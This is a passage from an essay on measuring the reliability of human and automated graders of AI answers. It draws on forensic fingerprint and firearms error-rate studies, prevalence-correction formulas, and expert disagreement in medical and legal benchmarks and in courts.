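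The easiest remedy is to state what the evaluators did not assess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this well, stating that its results cover only the questions without images and should not be read as a score on the whole test. Of the test's 279 current questions, 172 need an image. Readers can therefore see exactly what is missing. Broad warnings that an evaluation "has limitations" are far less useful because they apply equally to every evaluation.

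Such a statement helps only readers who see it and know what to make of it, and a vague one leaves the problem to them, much as judges left unreliable testimony to the jury. Its position also matters. Xu and colleagues disclosed who their evaluators were, but anyone who read only the abstract would have learned that experts preferred the system on 27 of 30 topics. They could have reported the computer science result as the expert verdict and the other nine topics separately, as the opinion of informed outsiders. Their system would still have beaten the same rival on 18 of the 21 computer science topics.

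## Measuring how often an evaluator is wrong

Evaluators who are properly trained in the right field still make mistakes. Anyone who relies on their verdicts needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong and in which direction, because passing a dangerous answer usually does more harm than flagging a safe one. Forensic scientists have studied how often fingerprint and bullet examiners make mistakes, and have argued over almost every step of the research. Much of what they learned applies to graders of AI answers, who should be easier to test because they already receive their work on a screen.

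### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a grader reads a model's answers to medical questions and flags those that seem unsafe. Flagging a safe answer is a false positive, and passing an unsafe one is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that the grader passes. A grader who flags 45 of 50 unsafe answers and passes 190 of 200 safe ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The false negative rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 5%.

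"Positive" means that the grader found what he or she was looking for, so organisers have to state what that was. They should also report both rates, because overall accuracy can be misleading. This grader was right about 235 of 250 answers, or 94%, but someone who passed every answer without reading it would have been right about 80% of them. If only 2% of the answers had been unsafe, that person would have scored 98%.

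People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. This grader's false positive rate was only 5%, but 10 of its 55 flags, or 18%, were wrong.

### How researchers measured examiners

In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners comparisons to which the researchers know the answers, and count the mistakes without trying to follow the examiners' reasoning. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large one for fingerprints. The researchers gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 pairs came from different fingers, and the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people to find prints that looked similar. Examiners could declare a match, rule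 one out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the crime-scene print as too poor to use.

The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that did match. Five people made all the false matches, but 85% of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion. Many had probably made wrong exclusions in their own work without finding out, since 65% said they were unaware of having made one since their training. Years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Certified examiners reached definite conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

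Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners avoid false matches partly because their profession regards them as worse than wrong exclusions. That makes sense when a false match can send someone to prison. An organiser looking for dangerous AI answers would usually prefer false alarms to missed dangers, because a second reader can dismiss a false alarm but nobody looks again at an answer the grader has passed.

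Most of the participants were volunteers, all knew they were in a study, and two of its four authors worked for the FBI Laboratory, so the 0.1% may be too low for ordinary work. But the pairs were difficult, and the participants worked without the second examiner who normally checks a match. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second check would probably have caught them all. PCAST, the presidential council that reviewed forensic methods in 2016, put the error rate in the FBI's own fingerprint studies at roughly 1 in several hundred. People who played jurors in an online experiment had guessed 1 in 5.5 million.

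The FBI's later study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), had similar results with 156 examiners and a much larger database. The examiners falsely declared a match in 0.2% of responses to prints from different fingers, and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs. One examiner made most of the false matches. The average error rate for a profession, or for a panel of graders, is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the person who did a particular piece of work.

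Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. Their false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and their false negative rates were 2.87% and 1.87%. A small number of examiners made most of the errors.

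### What PCAST required

PCAST held that training, experience and good professional practice cannot take the place of measured accuracy. It set these conditions for a study that is meant to establish a method's error rate:

- the study has enough examiners and samples, and the samples resemble those in real cases;
- neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers;
- the researchers settle the design and the analysis before they see the results;
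- people with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study;
- other scientists can inspect the data;
- several separate groups reach similar results.

Ordinary casework cannot show how often an evaluator is wrong, because mistakes can go undiscovered. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed the FBI had discovered every mistake. An organiser who trusts a panel of graders because nobody has complained makes the same assumption.

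The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had written its own criteria without showing that scientists accepted them, and had not explained how many studies would be enough. The second objection is fair, but the first is weaker because most of the criteria are standard in medicine, as the statisticians Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*. They judged 28 firearms studies by the principles that American regulators apply to diagnostic tests. None had calculated beforehand how many guns and examiners it needed, or shown that its participants and weapons were typical. With minor exceptions, the studies also mishandled inconclusive answers and missing responses, and gave error margins that were too narrow or gave none.

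Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. That is a strict reading, since even a study of volunteers can show that errors occur. But they are right that a 1% error rate from such a study can't be applied to a particular laboratory. Similarly, if doctors volunteer to be tested on how well they evaluate AI answers, their error rate may not apply to doctors who didn't volunteer.

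### The dispute over inconclusive answers

The error rate of firearms examiners depends heavily on how researchers count "inconclusive". Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from two models of pistol. Their combined results were:

| Truth | Examiner said same gun | Examiner said different guns | Inconclusive |
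|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (911 comparisons) | 851 | 1 | 59 |
| Different guns (900 comparisons) | 5 | 572 | 323 |

Five false matches in 900 comparisons is a false positive rate of 0.6%. Excluding the 323 inconclusive answers raises the rate to 0.9% (5 in 577), and counting them as errors raises it to 36% (328 in 900).

Firearms examiners say that "inconclusive" is never wrong, because it makes no claim about the gun, and some bullets are too damaged to compare. Maria Cuellar replied in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who answered "inconclusive" to her exam questions would plainly not know the answers. Other researchers propose that a panel decide which comparisons are clear enough for a definite answer. Guyll and colleagues report the objection that such a panel could be wrong and mark down an examiner who had correctly identified the gun.

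PCAST wanted error rates calculated without inconclusive answers. In its extreme example, examiners make 1,000 comparisons and return 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches. An error rate of 1% would be misleading because every definite answer was wrong, and jurors mostly hear definite answers. But a rate for definite answers alone can also mislead. In an earlier firearms study that Guyll and colleagues discuss, examiners made false matches in 1% of the different-gun comparisons, called 34% inconclusive and correctly ruled out a match in only 65%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers makes the examiners appear to have been right more than 98% of the time.

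The choice does not always matter this much. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticised a study of handwriting examiners for including inconclusive answers in the total, but removing them raised the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), who wrote the study, answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong and had also published the rate without them.

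Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, propose publishing the full table of results instead of arguing over a single error rate. They point out that an examiner who calls everything inconclusive has an error rate of zero and is useless. One participant in a study by Ulery and colleagues came close, making no wrong exclusions but correctly excluding only 5% of the prints from different fingers.

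The full table is best for AI graders too, because it also shows whether inconclusive answers follow a pattern. In the cartridge-case study, examiners were about 5.5 times as likely to say "inconclusive" when the guns were different. If graders choose "cannot tell" more often for unsafe answers than for safe ones, dropping the "cannot tell" items makes the model look safer than it is.

### Why announced tests understate error

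Announced tests are often easier than casework, and this was true of the fingerprint tests that Garrett and Mitchell collected. People who know they are being tested may also change how they decide. An examiner who would make five mistakes in 100 ordinary cases can avoid all five on a test by calling every doubtful comparison inconclusive. According to Undark, firearms examiners estimate that their inconclusive rate in casework is about 20%, while the rate in some studies exceeded 50%. Harder test items may explain part of that gap, so it does not prove that examiners were more cautious because they were being tested.

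The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory independent of the police, has tried to remove the problem by hiding the tests. In December 2015 it began to slip mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Staff in a separate quality division fire guns that the police have set aside for destruction, or guns from other sources, and mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiner will not see. They then package the evidence as the police would. Mock cases make up about 5% of the workload, or roughly one a month.

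In the first 51 cases, no examiner declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but examiners called 31% of the same-gun comparisons and 74% of the different-gun comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory accepted inconclusive answers as satisfactory and had made some of the items difficult on purpose. Two examiners also had to agree on each result, so the figures measure the laboratory's procedure rather than any one examiner's skill.

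Three of the 11 examiners identified mock cases despite the disguise, one of them because a gun smelled too old. The director offered a gift card to anyone who spotted a mock case and charged a dollar for a false accusation. In *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and members of the laboratory reported that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Undark found that other researchers disputed the analysis and that the journal had opened an investigation. The result is plausible, but it does not reliably measure the size of the effect, because the group was small and recognition was not randomly assigned.

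Blind tests can also reveal failures that are not the examiner's fault. CSAFE (2025) reports that Houston's fingerprint examiners made no false matches in blind tests, but found no match for 41% of the test prints even though the right finger was in the database. When the database search returned the right candidate, examiners wrongly rejected it only twice, so most of the misses began with the search. An announced test in which examiners are given two prints to compare would have skipped that stage. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be software that cuts off the end of a long answer before the grader sees it.

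### What a perfect score proves

If an evaluator's true error rate is e, the chance of getting through n independent items without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no errors in 100 items, the true error rate could therefore reasonably be as high as 3%, and PCAST wanted jurors to hear that figure instead of "zero". With no errors in 300 items, the bound falls to 1%. The shortcut is less accurate for small tests. For 10 items it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

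Houston's examiners made no false matches, but they gave a definite answer in only 37 of the 143 different-gun comparisons. That puts the upper bound on their false-match rate at about 8%. Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats the comparisons as independent and many came from the same mock case. The record is still good news, but examiners who made a false match 5% of the time would have had about a 15% chance of making none in 37 comparisons.

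### How a grader's errors distort the result

Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, s the grader's sensitivity and c the specificity. The grader correctly flags a share ps of all the answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)(1 − c), so:

reported rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

For a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives:

| True share unsafe | Reported share unsafe | Share of flags that are correct |
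|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 99% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The same grader slightly understates a common problem and greatly overstates a rare one. When almost all the answers are safe, almost all the flags come from the 5% of safe answers that the grader gets wrong, so the reported rate hardly changes with the true rate. A model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time would score 5.9%, and one that gives them 0.1% of the time would score 5.1%.

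Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test distorts the apparent frequency of a disease. It rearranges the formula above to recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the reported 6.7%, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for automated graders. The organiser estimates s and c from a sample of answers with trusted labels, called a calibration set, and reports a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both.

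That uncertainty can be as large as the estimate itself. Suppose the organiser tested the grader on 500 safe answers and measured a specificity of 95%. The true value could easily be anywhere from 93% to 97%. At 97% the corrected rate is 4.3%, and at 93% it is slightly below zero, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate turns negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the false positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines another problem, which is that the correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1. At exactly 1, the grader flags safe and unsafe answers equally often, so its flags carry no information.

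An alternative in the same paper starts with the unsafe rate among the human labels in the calibration sample. It then adds the automated grader's flag rate on the full set and subtracts its flag rate on the sample. This avoids dividing by a small number, but the organiser needs new human labels for each model tested. With Rogan and Gladen's method, one calibration can serve several models if the grader is equally accurate on all of them.

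That condition is strong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers corrected their results for these errors and repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates to get confidence intervals. They stated that the correction assumes the model is equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs. A grader who is good at spotting a wrong drug dose may be poor at spotting a missed diagnosis, so a single set of error rates may not suit every subject.

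A report of zero unsafe answers can also mislead. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure reported a rate of 0% for one batch of conversations. The paper concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate from such a report without independent human data. If an organiser has measured the grader's sensitivity, s, and the grader flags none of n answers, the true rate is at most about 3/(n × s). For 300 answers and a sensitivity of 20%, that limit is 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

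### Rare dangerous behaviour

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, and the grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 100,000 answers. The grader flags 90 of the 100 dangerous answers, along with 4,995 safe ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%. To demonstrate that, the grader would have to grade more than 3,000 safe test items without a false alarm.

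Adding a second reader is usually cheaper. If the second reader is as good as the first, makes independent mistakes, and rereads the 5,085 flagged answers, 81 dangerous answers and about 250 safe ones remain flagged. The share of flags that are correct rises from 1.8% to 24%. But the number of dangerous answers missed also rises, from 10 to 19, so the second reader should be more skilled or have more time than the first.

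Two readers also tend to make mistakes on the same items. Ulery and colleagues calculated that if examiners' mistakes were independent, two of them would both wrongly exclude a matching pair about 0.3% of the time. The rate in their data was 0.85%, because many examiners made mistakes on the same prints. Rereading flagged answers also doesn't find the dangerous ones that nobody flagged. To estimate how many there are, the organiser needs someone to carefully check a random sample of the answers that passed.

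### Designing a test for AI graders

An organiser might hire 20 doctors to mark 20,000 answers, 1,000 each, as safe, unsafe or "cannot tell". Before any marking starts, the organiser should write down what counts as unsafe, how to treat "cannot tell" in the analysis, and what score would disqualify a doctor. Otherwise the organiser may be tempted to find reasons to keep a distinguished doctor who does badly.

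The next step is to make the seeded items. To make an unsafe one, a specialist can take a sound answer and introduce a specific fault, such as multiplying a dose by ten or deleting the advice to call an ambulance. Because the fault is deliberate, the organiser knows the right verdict. Safe items take more work because someone has to establish that nothing is wrong with them. Several specialists should check each one without time pressure, and the organiser should discard any they disagree about.

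The difficulty of the test items has a large effect on the measured error rate. In the 2011 fingerprint study, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the same matching pair, so a handful of items like it could greatly change the rate. The seeded items should contain obvious and subtle faults in about the proportions that occur in real answers. The organiser can roughly estimate those proportions by taking time to review a few hundred ordinary answers. Reporting the results for easy and hard items separately also helps.

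Graders should know that some items are tests, but not which ones or how many. In many older firearms studies, as Guyll and colleagues note, every cartridge case had a match somewhere in the set, so an examiner only had to pick the closest one. Similarly, a grader who learns that each batch contains one planted fault can stop looking after finding it. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that the recent FBI study avoided this problem by not telling examiners what proportion of their pairs matched.

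Seeded items also have to look like the rest of the work. Peter Stout, the director of the Houston laboratory, told Undark that his staff struggle to make test bullets look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall. Text is easier to disguise, but a careless edit can leave an answer that contradicts itself. Before using the seeded items, the organiser can ask a few people to try to pick them out, and then rewrite any they identify. During marking, graders could report any item they suspect is a test, as in Houston, so the organiser can analyse those items separately. The staff who answer graders' questions should not know which items are tests either.

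If 50 of each doctor's items are tests, half of them unsafe, a doctor who misses none of the 25 unsafe ones could still have a true miss rate of about 11%. Twenty-five unsafe items are enough to detect a very poor grader but not to rank the good ones. The whole panel would grade unsafe answers 500 times, which is enough for a useful average. The organiser could make 200 different test items and give each to five doctors, to see whether mistakes come from particular items or particular people. The confidence interval has to account for using the same doctors and items repeatedly, or it will be too narrow, which is one of the flaws that Cuellar and colleagues found in the firearms studies.

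Graders should be given some items a second time, later in the project, to check their consistency. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Retesting can identify graders who often reverse their verdicts, and who must therefore be wrong some of the time, but it can't detect an error that a grader repeats. Adding new test items throughout the project would show whether graders become careless as they tire.

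The organiser should then publish the full table of verdicts, with the numbers of graders and items, the upper bounds, and the range between the best and worst graders. The organiser should also report how many graders dropped out or skipped items, since those who struggled may have been the most likely to leave.

### Cost, leaks and missing answers

Marking 20,000 answers at three minutes each takes the doctors 1,000 hours, and the 1,000 test markings add only 5% to that. Making the test items takes longer. If two specialists each spend half an hour on every item, 200 items take 200 hours, so the whole test adds about a quarter to the labour. A large developer can manage that, but an academic group that wants to grade 500 answers would spend more time on the test than on the evaluation. Small groups could share a pool of items, or at least state that they have not measured their graders'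 error rates.

Hidden tests are easier to insert into AI evaluation than into forensic casework, because grading AI answers is fully electronic. Ulery and colleagues thought that such tests might be infeasible where examiners handle physical evidence, but that a laboratory could insert them into fully electronic casework. Houston has nonetheless run them with physical evidence, and *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes mock cases in laboratory sections that range from toxicology to digital evidence.

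Shared items are more likely to leak. Graders may discuss them, and items that reach the internet may end up in an automated grader's training data. PCAST wanted test problems released after each test so that scientists could judge whether they were suitable, which conflicts with reusing them. A workable compromise is to retire and publish part of the pool each year and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest in confidence. Varying the faults planted in an answer also makes memorising it less useful. If graders do much better on old items than on new ones of similar difficulty, the organiser has good reason to suspect a leak.

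The lack of known answers is harder to overcome. Organisers can plant a fault in an answer, which gives them a known error to test for even when specialists would disagree about the rest of the answer. Sometimes a later diagnosis or laboratory result shows which answer was right. A panel's consensus is a weaker standard because the whole panel may be wrong, so organisers should report the result as agreement with the panel, not accuracy. Where qualified experts disagree, there may be no error rate to measure. Tests on settled questions are still useful in such fields, because a grader who overlooks a tenfold overdose is unlikely to be reliable on the questions that divide specialists.

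## Medical and legal answers on which qualified experts disagree

Two competent doctors may give opposite verdicts on the same chatbot reply because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking an allergy in the patient's history. Or both may have read the reply carefully and differ because doctors in general disagree about the treatment. In that case the organiser cannot use seeded items to settle which doctor is right, but still has to score the reply.

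Courts have the same difficulty whenever each side calls a respectable expert. They have developed several ways to handle it, and an AI model's score can depend heavily on which one an organiser copies.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can look impressive when nearly all the answers are good. Suppose two physicians mark the same 200 answers. Each accepts 90% of them, and they agree on 85%:

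| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 165 | 15 |
| First physician rejects | 15 | 5 |

Two people who accepted 90% of the answers at random would both accept 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders used:

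kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means that the graders always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. The physicians' low kappa reflects a real problem, because each rejected 20 answers but only five rejections were shared. An organiser looking for unsafe answers would get a largely different list from each of them. If they had each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

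Kappa becomes unreliable when almost every verdict is the same. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters scored 110 chatbot replies to patients' questions about blood vessels and surgery. On two clinical scales they gave the same score 98.2% of the time, differing on two replies. Yet weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.491, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 1. Organisers should therefore publish percent agreement, kappa and the full table of verdicts. Because two graders with the same misconception agree perfectly, none of these can be used to tell who was right.

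### How far doctors agree

OpenAI measured agreement between doctors for HealthBench, a test with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that the doctors wrote a median of 11 criteria for each example. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. To measure agreement, OpenAI had 186 doctors judge whether particular answers met these 34 criteria, which produced 60,896 judgements.

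Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed those judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer judged on one criterion. They decided 77% of the time that the answer met the criterion, so chance would have produced agreement in about 65% of cases. That puts kappa at a little under 0.4. Only two doctors judged the answer in 94% of cases, so disagreements usually had no majority.

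How an organiser treats those splits greatly affects the result. Answers met a criterion in about 66% of cases when both doctors had to say so, and in about 88% when one doctor's approval was enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement and found that doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. The rate was 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself. Unusually harsh or lenient doctors explained little of the disagreement, since removing the votes of seven such outliers lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty stood out clearly from the others either.

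This suggests that some apparent disagreements between experts come from incomplete questions, which organisers can fix by supplying the patient's age or current medicines. Adding these details would not resolve most disagreements, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The rate of disagreement may be low for real medical uncertainty because doctors who know that the evidence is unclear readily agree that a good answer should say so.

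No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish settled differences of opinion from lapses of attention. Such lapses could be common, since in a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The figures also cover only the 34 shared criteria, while most of a model's HealthBench score may depend on criteria that a doctor wrote for a single conversation.

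OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model about their work. At least three doctors reviewed each example and agreed on its criteria. This makes scoring easier, but readers of only the final version cannot tell which criteria the doctors had disagreed about.

Agreement figures also depend on how researchers define agreement. For a benchmark of medical safety, specialists gave 4,249 possible actions three ratings each, 12,747 in all, and agreed 95.5% of the time. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which presents the benchmark, counted ratings within two points of each other as agreement, on an adapted version of a scale that normally runs from 1 to 9. The figure also describes actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, so it apparently leaves out the middle of the scale, where specialists are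 most likely to differ.

How often physicians agree also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 77% agreement between physicians on one set of cases and 88% on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on whether answers were correct 80% to 89% of the time, with average kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. They agreed much less about which questions were difficult, so an organiser who sorts test items by difficulty should not rely on one doctor's opinion.

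### Two oncologists and fifty cases

Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested whether specialists agreed on a narrower question. They wrote fictional cases of lung cancer, each with a proposed drug, and gave 50 of them to two oncologists who regularly treat the disease. Each oncologist decided independently whether the case supported the drug, partly supported it, did not support it, or lacked the information needed to decide.

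The oncologists chose the same label in 34 cases (68%), and kappa was 0.553. This kappa is far higher than in the example of the two physicians, even though they agreed on 85% of answers, because with four labels in use the oncologists would have agreed by chance only about 28% of the time. Ashrafi and colleagues chose 30 of the cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so the oncologists would probably agree more often on ordinary cases.

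Many of the oncologists' disagreements were about whether the case included enough information to judge the drug, or whether the drug was the best choice for the patient. One oncologist may be willing to act on an incomplete record while another wants another test first. Neither is necessarily mistaken, but with only four labels to choose from, they have to give different answers.

Specialists agree more when the question is narrow and, presumably, when guidelines cover it. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, evaluators scored AI advice on managing blood-thinning drugs around surgery without knowing which model wrote it. Depending on the model, they agreed 85% to 95% of the time on whether the advice was usable in practice (kappa 0.70 to 0.86). Their scores for the advice on stopping medication matched every time.

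### How far lawyers agree

Lawyers disagreed about marks long before AI. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a marking guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 means that marks differ only because the essays differ. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

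Averaging works because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k similar graders is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 17 graders and r = 0.58, the formula gives 0.96, the figure for the professors. It also fits doctors' ratings. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of questions about diabetic kidney disease, the reliability of accuracy ratings rose from 0.647 for one rater to 0.902 for the average of five. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share, and it can produce a mark that no grader would defend.

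*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam in which eight AI models and 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the bar answered three essay questions on business law. Three practising lawyers, all trained as bar examiners, marked the answers without knowing that any came from a model. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the people averaged 12.0. These scores compare the models with people trying to enter the profession, not with experienced lawyers.

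All three examiners marked the same 15 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle several graders and numerical marks. On two of the questions it was 0.75, and on the third it was −0.34, which is worse than chance. The overall figure is very uncertain because there were so few answers, but the examiners' comments make the cause of their disagreement clear.

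Part of the third question was whether a company had to pay for refrigerators that a director had ordered without authority. One candidate correctly concluded that it did and discussed the seller's good faith, but did not name the section of the Thai code that protects good-faith sellers. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable without that section and gave 1 out of 10. The other two thought the candidate had explained the substance of the rule, and gave 7 and 8. The official marking rules did not cover such an omission. All three examiners had noticed it, so a more attentive examiner would not have resolved the dispute.

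More detailed marking rules can prevent some of these disputes. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who marked answers issue by issue reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.87. Nagl cites a German study in which the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. But graders who follow a detailed scheme may agree because they all deduct marks for a sound argument that the scheme's author did not foresee. German exam law addresses this by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though they may still give it fewer marks if the argument is weak.

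Other legal benchmarks had lower agreement. Three legal experts who scored Swiss exam answers for *LEXam* (2025) had a weighted kappa of 0.49 and differed by about two points out of ten on average. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had three attorneys judge legal research by AI models on 341 criteria, and reports that they agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. If each attorney's own vote counted towards that majority, they disagreed on about half of the criteria, since two of the three agree with the majority even in a split vote. If the 83.4% is instead the agreement between pairs of attorneys, which is how Nagl reads the kappa, they disagreed on about a quarter. Publishing the number of unanimous verdicts would have avoided this ambiguity.

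### Professionals who compare finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals rank work from 44 occupations, including legal work, rather than score it with marking schemes. The professionals saw a task and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one by an AI model and one by an experienced person in the same occupation. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The human baseline is stronger than in the Thai study because the professionals who did the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience.

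The graders' average agreement was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each preference as 1 for the model, 0 for the person and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1, so a tie from one grader and a win from the other count as half an agreement. They did not correct for chance, arguing that measures such as kappa apply less directly to these scores. However, weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores. Graders who chose at random would average at least 0.5 on this measure, so the figure corrected for chance cannot be much above 0.42.

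That figure, an average over strong and weak models, is similar to the rough figure for HealthBench, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Graders agreed most about the weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as models improve.

Choosing the better of two answers may still be easier than scoring each one. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising attorneys judged legal answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices matched the intended order almost perfectly, but their scores on a detailed checklist barely reflected it. The levels were artificially distinct, and a ranking does not show whether even the best answer is safe to use.

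### How courts deal with experts who disagree

Cross-examination, the traditional way to test expert testimony, can expose a plain mistake, but a witness under attack has little reason to admit that the opposing expert is partly right. Graders who had to defend their verdicts in public would probably be just as reluctant to concede.

English civil courts can instead order the experts to meet before trial, usually without the lawyers, and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. Australian courts popularised another method, concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing", in which experts from both sides give evidence together. The judge takes them through the disputed points, and they can answer and question each other directly. The judge can then hear whether they disagree about the facts, the science or how much risk is acceptable. The method favours fluent and confident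 speakers, and a junior expert may hesitate to contradict an eminent one.

Evaluation organisers can easily copy the joint statement. Graders first mark each answer alone because, as Nagl notes, a mark they have already seen influences their own. Those who disagree then exchange written reasons. If a grader admits to having missed something, such as an allergy, the organiser can correct the verdict. If the graders assumed different things about the patient, the question needs more detail, and if they read a criterion differently, the criterion needs rewriting. Any remaining disagreement is probably a real difference of opinion. The organiser should also keep the original marks, since some graders will change theirs only to be polite.

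Doing this for every disputed HealthBench case would take about 6,600 exchanges. If each took two doctors five minutes, that would be about 1,100 hours of doctors' time. A large project might therefore do it for a random sample and for the answers with the most serious consequences.

Courts can also avoid a contest between experts by using only one. In England a judge may direct both sides to share a single joint expert, which saves money in smaller cases. American federal judges may appoint their own experts but rarely do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. They reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases in question. A neutral expert has no client to please, but a court that hears from only one may not learn that equally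 qualified colleagues would have given a different opinion.

### Bolam and Bolitho

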